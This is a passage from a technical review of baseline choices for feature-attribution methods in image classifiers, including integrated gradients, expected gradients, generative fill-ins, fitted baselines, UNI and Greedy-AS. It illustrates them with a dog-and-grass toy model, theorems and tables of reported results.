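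Dropping tokens also suits only methods that switch patches fully on or off, such as occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value. Integrated gradients needs a series of blends between the baseline and the picture, and there is no obvious way to partly drop a token. Jain and colleagues had the same problem with a method that fades patches gradually, and had to leave the transformer out of that test.

Under layer masking, whether a black pixel can get credit depends on its neighbours. If the pixel is surrounded by snow, layer masking fills it with the snow's brightness, so the input changes and the pixel can get credit. If the pixel is deep inside a uniformly black coat, layer masking fills it with black again, so it gets essentially zero credit, much as flat areas do under LIME's default fill. Masking a larger area can have more effect, because the network's final average may leave out part of that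 area.

Balasubramanian and Feizi came closest to testing these arguments in an experiment on the shape of the mask. They removed whole objects along their outlines and checked whether ResNet-50 could still name them. As a control, they cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which destroyed the shape but kept the total area the same. For sunglasses and obelisks, switching from the control to the object-shaped mask lowered accuracy much less with black or grey fills than with layer masking, apparently because the network could recognise these objects from the shape of the hole.

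Balasubramanian and Feizi add that the fills resemble these objects, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are generally grey. Painting black sunglasses black may barely change them, which is the problem behind baseline bias. But a sunglasses-shaped hole would reveal sunglasses of any colour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of colour from that of shape. Some errors clearly did involve colour, since the network often misclassified the prairie grouse as a black grouse when the masks were black.

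None of these studies compares how much credit dark and bright patches get when they are blacked out with how much they get when they are dropped from a transformer's input. An experimenter could test this directly with the black squares that Brocki and Chung added to photographs, by making each square fill exactly one patch and training the transformer to detect it. Blacking out that patch would leave the image unchanged, so occlusion with black would have to give it zero credit. If dropping the patch changed the prediction from "square" to "no square", the patch would get the credit it deserves.

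## Alternatives to a fixed baseline and what each one favours

Dropping patches can give black areas credit, but it only works in a vision transformer. Other proposals work with ordinary networks and compare the picture with a different single image, many images, generated content or an image fitted to the network. Another approach looks for very small changes that alter the prediction, instead of removing features. All of these can give a dark dog credit, but each tends to leave something else without it.

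### A different baseline for each picture

One way to keep pixels from losing credit by matching the baseline is to put the baseline as far from the picture as possible, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls the maximum distance baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline is 1 where the picture's value is below 0.5 and 0 where it is above 0.5. Every value is then between 0.5 and 1 away from its baseline, so distance alone can favour one value over another by at most two to one. This baseline favours black and white most and mid-grey least.

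The farthest baseline contains a lot of information about the picture, so the method no longer compares the picture with missing information. For a dark dog on bright grass, the baseline is a white dog on black grass with the same outline, and a network that relies on outlines may still recognise it. The baseline also switches from white to black in the middle of the scale. The method compares a pixel at 0.49 with white and a pixel at 0.51 with black, so in a linear model two almost identical greys with the same slope get credits of opposite sign. The farthest baseline also did poorly on the tabular data that Haug and colleagues tested.

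A blurred copy of the picture looks more like missing information to a person. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that is similar to its neighbours, so this baseline favours fine detail. A smooth black coat or a smooth white wall gets credit near its edges and little in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues point out that if the main subject is already out of focus, blurring leaves it unchanged. Choi and colleagues show this on artificially blurred photographs, where integrated gradients with a blurred baseline failed to pick out meaningful features. They add that a network trained on blurred pictures may be at least as confident about the blurred baseline as about the original.

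A random-noise baseline does not favour texture. If each of its colour values is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that all three land within 0.05 of a coat pixel whose values are all 0.05 is one in a thousand. Many pixels will still be fairly close to the baseline by chance and others far from it, which makes the map speckled. The noise can also be centred on the pixel's own value, with values outside the valid range excluded.

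The table applies these baselines to the dog-and-grass model, $f = 3(1 - d) + g$, with the dog at 0.05 and the grass at 0.8. The dog fills a third of the picture. The credits for the noise baseline are averages over many draws.

| Baseline | Dog's credit | Grass's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest valid colour | 2.85 | 0.80 |
| Narrow blur, away from edges | 0 | 0 |
| Blur so wide that only the picture's mean remains | 1.50 | 0.25 |
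| Noise over the full range | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Noise centred on the pixel, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The two blurs produce very different results, so the term "blurred baseline" means little without the blur width. In the last row, the noise is centred on each pixel's value, so it is as likely to brighten the pixel as to darken it, and in a linear model these changes cancel. The dog gets 0.15 only because its brightness is so close to zero that excluding values below zero makes the average noise positive.

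### Averaging over many baselines

Averaging removes the speckle from random baselines, and it also allows the use of real photographs as baselines. Expected gradients does both. For baselines $x'$ drawn from a distribution $D$, the credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

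A program draws one baseline from $D$ and one position $\alpha$ on the line from that baseline to the picture, computes the slope there, and multiplies it by the distance between the two. It averages the results over many draws. The credits add up to the output for the picture minus the average output for the baselines. $D$ is usually the training data, so that the baselines cover the range of values an unknown pixel might have had.

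Averaging over baselines removes the exact form of the bias, except for a feature that matches every baseline. But Hsieh and colleagues prove that some averaged methods have a new blind spot.

**Theorem A.2.** Suppose a method's credits have the form $\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[(x_i - x'_i)\, K_i(f, x)]$. If $x_i = \mathbb{E}[x'_i]$, then $\phi_i = 0$.

*Proof.* $K_i$ does not depend on the baseline, so we can factor it out of the average to get $\phi_i = (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])\, K_i(f, x)$. The first factor is zero, so $\phi_i = 0$.

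Their example is layer-wise relevance propagation averaged over several baselines. The theorem doesn't cover expected gradients, where the slope depends on which baseline the program has drawn. In a linear model, however, the slope is the same number $a_i$ everywhere, and the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = a_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big).$$

Averaging over a million photographs then gives the same credits as using their mean as a single baseline, and a pixel of the mean colour gets zero. The ImageNet mean is about 0.45 when averaged over the three colour channels. With that baseline for both regions, the dark dog gets 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 and the grass gets 0.35. A dog at 0.45 would get zero. Explanations for great grey owls, which got worse when Brocki and Chung rescaled the pixels to make zero a mid-grey, would also be poor with this baseline.

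Nonlinear models soften this. Suppose the output is a sum of separate responses, $f = c + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$, where each $h_i$ can have any shape. Integrated gradients with baseline $x'$ gives feature $i$ the credit $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$, so the average is

$$\phi_i = h_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[h_i(x'_i)\big].$$

A feature now gets zero credit when the model's response to it is average, regardless of whether the feature's value is average. The earlier dark-grey detector peaks at brightness 0.2 and outputs zero at 0 and above 0.4. With baselines spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average response is 0.2. A pixel at 0.2 therefore gets a credit of 0.8, while black, mid-grey and white pixels all get −0.2 because they lack the shade that sets off the detector. The mid-grey pixel gets this credit even though its value, 0.5, is the mean of the baselines. Only pixels at 0.04 and 0.36, where the response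 equals the average of 0.2, get zero.

When features interact, no formula this simple applies. Hsieh and colleagues expect values far from the baseline distribution to get more credit than values close to it, and leave measuring this to future work. The detector shows that this expectation can fail for a particular response, but it is still a reasonable default because it holds exactly in linear models. Averaging over real images thus tends to favour unusual brightness, much as Merrick and Taly found that averaged Shapley values under-credit common values. This favours dark dogs, because black is far from average.

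The choice of distribution can matter more than the averaging itself. If the noise is centred on the picture, the mean baseline is the picture itself, so every credit in a linear model is zero. For a smooth nonlinear model and bell-shaped noise with variance $\sigma^2$, ignoring the limits of the pixel range, integration by parts gives

$$\phi_i = -\sigma^2 \int_0^1 t\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i^2}\right] dt,$$

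where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The credit depends on how the response bends and not on how steep it is. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this version as quite similar to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, apart from two differences. One of these is large, though. SmoothGrad multiplies the slope by the noisy pixel value instead of the noise alone, so in a linear model it gives $a_i x_i$, the credit for a zero baseline, where the other method gives nothing.

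Expected gradients also needs more computation than integrated gradients. It averages over both baselines and positions, and it needs more samples to converge. Hsieh and colleagues timed it at 64 seconds for an ImageNet picture, against 0.14 seconds for integrated gradients.

The brightness-binned comparison shows only that credit moves towards dark pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tests whether the extra work produces better maps. Its first test overwrote the top-ranked pixels in 1,000 correctly classified photographs, using 500 samples for every baseline. In most cases, the network's score fell fastest when the baselines were training images or full-range noise. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, which may be another case of a method sharing its baseline with the test. A second test overwrote a box around the centre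 of each map's credit. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the best baseline depended on the version of integrated gradients, so no single replacement for black was best there either.

### Filling the gap with generated content

Averaging over training images still pastes pixels from one photograph into another, or blends the two. A generative model can instead replace the removed features with content that fits the rest of the image. A feature's credit is then how much the output falls when generated content replaces it. Hsieh and colleagues cite *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2019) as an example.

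The dark dog's credit depends on how much of it the method removes. If the method removes the whole dog and the generator fills the space with grass at 0.8, the dog gets 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. If the generator fills the space with another dog of average brightness, say 0.5, the credit is 1.35. But if the method removes only a small patch of the coat, the generator will probably fill the gap with black fur to match the fur around it. The patch then gets almost no credit, as it would with a black baseline. The same would happen to a patch of white fur, because the method favours content that is hard to predict from its surroundings.

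Picard and colleagues show how filling removed regions with a generator can hide a serious fault in a classifier. In their well-known example, a network distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a method removes the snow, the generator replaces it with more snow to match the winter scene. If the method removes the animal, the generator fills that space with snow too, adding to the evidence the network was using.

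Suppose the network's score is the share of the picture covered by snow, and the animal covers the other 30 per cent. Removing the snow leaves the score at 0.7, so the snow gets zero credit. Removing the animal raises the score to 1, so the animal gets −0.3. An auditor would see no sign that the network depends on the background.

Their objection concerns generators used in the Deletion test, but it applies equally to explanations. The zero doesn't tell the auditor what the network uses. It could be defended as showing that the snow adds no information when the rest of the picture already implies it, which could be a useful fact about winter photographs. The fine-tuned transformer of Covert, Kim and Lee has the same limitation in principle, because it too infers the hidden patches from the visible ones.

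Picard and colleagues also tried two quite different masks on one image, a random scatter of pixels and a more structured selection. The generator rebuilt almost the same picture from both, so both selections would get similar Deletion scores. This makes it hard to tell the generator's effect from the classifier's. More practically, Hsieh and colleagues point out that some fields have no accurate generative model.

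### An image that silences the last layer

After rejecting generated fill-ins, Picard and colleagues decided that a baseline for the Deletion and Insertion tests should remove as much information as possible while keeping the altered picture close to the training pictures. They measured the first by how far the class scores fell and the second by the distance measure described earlier. Among the usual baselines, those that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training pictures.

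They also gave a ResNet-50 pictures that each consisted entirely of one baseline. For most of the eight baselines shown, the network confidently predicted some class. A picture that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence for the network, so they fit the baseline to each network separately.

The method builds an image out of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the average for the dataset, which keeps the image somewhat natural, and searches only over the waves' positions. If $r$ is the list of strengths, $\varphi$ the list of positions, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ the operation that adds up the waves, and $f_\ell$ the part of the network before its last layer, the baseline is

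$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi^*}\big), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

The ideal baseline image produces only zeros as input to the last layer, so the class scores equal that layer's bias terms. The images look very different across networks. Picard and colleagues report that this baseline removes information more efficiently than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data, although the search may not find the best possible image.

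The dog-and-grass model shows why setting signals inside the network to zero differs from setting pixels to black. Suppose the model's last layer receives two signals, $1 - d$ for the darkness of the dog and $g$ for the brightness of the grass, and adds them with weights 3 and 1. Both signals are zero when the dog is white and the grass is black. The dog gets 2.85 and the grass 0.80 against that baseline, which add up to the full score of 3.65. The dog now receives the 3 points that a black baseline left unassigned.

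A real network makes this harder, because a dog can appear anywhere in the frame while the baseline is the same for every photograph. The baseline image has its own light and dark areas, and Theorem A.1 still applies if someone uses that image for integrated gradients. A dark dog would lose credit if it lay over a dark area of the baseline, but not if it were elsewhere in the frame. Picard and colleagues tested the image only for grading explanations, so its effect on heatmaps is an open question.

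### Learned baseline values

Another way to fit the baseline is to choose the values that make the network's behaviour simplest to describe. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?*, split a network's output into the effects of single features and of combinations of features. Poorly chosen baseline values create extra effects, so the method learns values that keep the description sparse.

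In a variant of the dog example, let the score be $f = (1 - d)\,g$, so that a dark dog raises the score only when the grass is bright. The picture scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With a black baseline, restoring the grass alone gives 0.80, and restoring the dog as well lowers that to 0.76. Describing the score takes two effects, 0.80 for the grass and −0.04 for the combination, and the baseline Shapley values are −0.02 for the dog and 0.78 for the grass. With a white dog and black grass as the baseline, restoring either region alone gives zero. The only effect is 0.76 for the combination, and each region gets 0.38.

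In this model, choosing the baseline that gives the simpler description means the dark dog gets credit. In the original model, where the dog and the grass contribute separately, black, grey and white baselines all leave two effects, so counting effects gives no reason to prefer one colour. The criterion also makes sense only over many inputs, because for a single picture the sparsest description comes from a baseline identical to the picture, which leaves no effects. The chosen baseline is still one value per feature, so by Theorem A.3 any feature that equals its baseline value gets zero credit.

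### UNI: a baseline next to the picture

Choi and colleagues fit the baseline to the picture as well as to the network. Their method, UNI, borrows from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular examples:

1. Take one step in the network's weights that makes it worse at classifying this picture.
2. Keep the outputs of this altered network as a target, and go back to the original network.
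3. Search for a small change to the picture that makes the original network's outputs match the target. The changed picture is the baseline.
4. Run integrated gradients from this baseline to the picture.

The change in step 3 has a fixed length of 0.25, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a standard ResNet input, that is about 0.0006 each. The baseline is almost identical to the picture on a measure of visual similarity, yet the six networks' confidence falls by 70 to 95 per cent. Choi and colleagues describe the baseline as featureless, but a person would still recognise a black dog in it. The search has found a change that misleads the network, which may or may not be the same as removing the features it used.

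UNI still multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that the search does not change gets no credit, but this distance no longer depends on how dark the pixel is. In the dog-and-grass model, suppose the search moves straight down the slope. It brightens the dog three times as much as it darkens the grass, and the slope for the dog is also three times as steep, so the dog gets nine times the credit. With a total length of 0.25, the credits are 0.71 and 0.08. In a linear model, these credits are proportional to the squared slopes, so UNI favours features where a small change has a large effect. In the investment example, it would favour the 1,000 dollars at the high yield over the 100,000 dollars that produced most of the forecast.

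Choi and colleagues present UNI as the remedy for the colour bias in their photographs with altered brightness or saturation. In these photographs, a black baseline also missed a butterfly's wings and a black jacket. They make the comparison with selected pictures and give no scores for it.

On ordinary photographs, UNI had the best Insertion score on all six networks, such as 0.71 against 0.32 for integrated gradients on a vision transformer. Another test correlates the total credit of random sets of pixels with the fall in output when those pixels are overwritten. UNI came first or tied for first on five of the six networks, but its correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18. These are absolute values, so a map with the wrong sign could score just as well.

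Its maps were harder to disrupt, too. After an attack designed to change the map without changing the predicted class, 41 per cent of UNI's top 1,000 pixels on the transformer stayed the same, against 17 per cent for integrated gradients. (Some caution is in order, because the results for two of the other networks, ResNet-18 and SwinT, are identical to the last digit in both robustness tables. That looks like a copying error.)

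### Greedy-AS: small changes in place of removal

UNI uses a small misleading change to build a baseline. Hsieh and colleagues do without the baseline and measure how small such a change can be. For a set of features $S$, they define

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ gets a different class, and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S.$$

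The quantity $\epsilon^*$ is the size of the smallest change to the features in $S$ that alters the prediction. If $S$ contains the features that matter, a small change should be enough. With those features held fixed, it should take a large change to the others to alter the prediction. An explanation therefore does well if $\epsilon^*$ is low for its top-ranked features and high for the rest.

Suppose the dog-and-grass model answers "dog" whenever its score is above 2. The picture scores 3.65, so the score has to fall by 1.65 to change the answer. Brightening the dog by 0.55 is enough. Changing only the grass would require darkening it by 1.65, to well below black. The definition permits this, although no photograph could show it. The dog ranks first because it needs a third as much change as the grass. If the dog were perfectly black, the changes would be 0.60 and 1.80, and the ratio would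 be the same.

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for large networks. Hsieh and colleagues use a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, which gives an upper bound. Their explanation method, Greedy-AS, then builds up the set of important features step by step:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Draw 5,000 random groups of the remaining features. Add each group in turn to the set and estimate $\epsilon^*$.
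3. Fit a linear regression that predicts $\epsilon^*$ from which features were in the group. The coefficients estimate each feature's Banzhaf value.
4. Move the best 5 per cent of the features into the set, and repeat from step 2.

The search uses random groups because features can matter together even when none of them matters alone. A simpler search that tested features one by one did much worse. On ImageNet, its top-ranked features had a perturbation score of 58.45, compared with 56.11 for a random ranking, where lower is better.

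Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with other methods on 100 examples from each dataset. The scores are areas under a curve, as the top-ranked set grows from 5 to 45 per cent of the features:

| Method | Digits: change the rest (higher is better) | Digits: change the top-ranked (lower is better) | ImageNet: change the rest | ImageNet: change the top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
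| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 |
| Plain gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 |
| Random ranking | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 |

Greedy-AS is best in every column, though its lead over the plain gradient in the last column isn't statistically significant. As Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge, this is hardly surprising, because Greedy-AS is designed to optimise these scores.

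The plain gradient also does well, which they attribute to its having no baseline. There may be a simpler reason. In a linear model whose output has to fall by $m$, the smallest change within $S$ has length

$$\epsilon^*_S = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} a_i^2}},$$

so the best set of any size consists of the features with the steepest slopes. A ranking by the size of the gradient is then optimal. Like UNI, the criterion measures sensitivity more than contribution.

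Other tests give some independent support. When Insertion and Deletion used random replacement values on ImageNet, Greedy-AS had the best Insertion score, 183.66 against 150.81 for expected gradients, and the second-best Deletion score after SHAP. On digits, it came first or second on Deletion with the four lighter test baselines, but sixth of nine with the black baseline. Theorem A.4 would predict a poor result with black, since Greedy-AS ranks some of the black background highly.

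In a small study of text explanations, 30 people with a computer science background marked the words they thought most relevant to each sentence's label. Greedy-AS matched their choices most closely, with a mean average precision of 0.76, against 0.73 for expected gradients and 0.61 for integrated gradients. This shows its choices look sensible, but people can't see which words the network used.

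None of these experiments sorts credit by brightness, so how much more credit Greedy-AS gives to dark objects in photographs remains unmeasured.

The method is also slow and rather unstable. The next table gives the time for one ImageNet picture, on a graphics card from 2017, and a sensitivity score measured on digits. The score is the largest share of the top 20 per cent of pixels that drops out of the selection when the picture changes by a length of at most 0.1:

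| Method | Seconds per ImageNet picture | Sensitivity on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Expected gradients | 64 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 112 | 0.52 |
| Greedy-AS | 136 | 0.61 |

Greedy-AS takes nearly a thousand times as long as integrated gradients just to find the top 20 per cent of the features. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that Greedy-AS is sensitive because tiny changes to the input can change the network's own decisions. A more robust network or some smoothing might reduce this sensitivity. Expected gradients probably has the lowest sensitivity in the table because it uses averaging.

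### Whether a limit on size brings its own preference

UNI still relies on an outside assumption, although Choi and colleagues claim that it removes them all and leaves only the model's own biases. Like Greedy-AS, it needs a measure of the size of a change, which someone has to choose. Both use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. This norm treats a step of 0.1 the same for a black pixel and a white one, so it doesn't favour either colour directly.

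It does affect how a large, faint area compares with a single strong pixel. Suppose the output has to fall by 10. One feature has a slope of 10, and a separate area contains 100 features with a slope of 1 each:

| Measure of size | Change needed in the single feature | Change needed in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | 1 | 0.1 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 1 |
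| Sum of all changes | 1 | 10 |

For the same network, the area looks ten times as important as the single feature under the first measure, equally important under the second, and a tenth as important under the third. A researcher who explains predictions in terms of patches could therefore move a textured background up or down the ranking by changing the norm.

The pixel range can also matter. If the attack has to produce a valid picture, it can brighten a black pixel but not darken it, so it can't use any black pixel that would have to get darker to alter the prediction. White pixels have the opposite restriction, and mid-grey pixels can move either way. The definition of $\epsilon^*_S$ has no such limit, but it therefore allows colours that don't exist.

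Units are a greater problem outside images. In the investment example, recording the first investment in thousands of dollars raises its slope from 1.05 to 1,050 per unit, while the second investment's slope stays at 10. A method based on the size of changes would then rank the first investment higher. Integrated gradients avoids this problem as long as the baseline is converted too, as in the temperature example.
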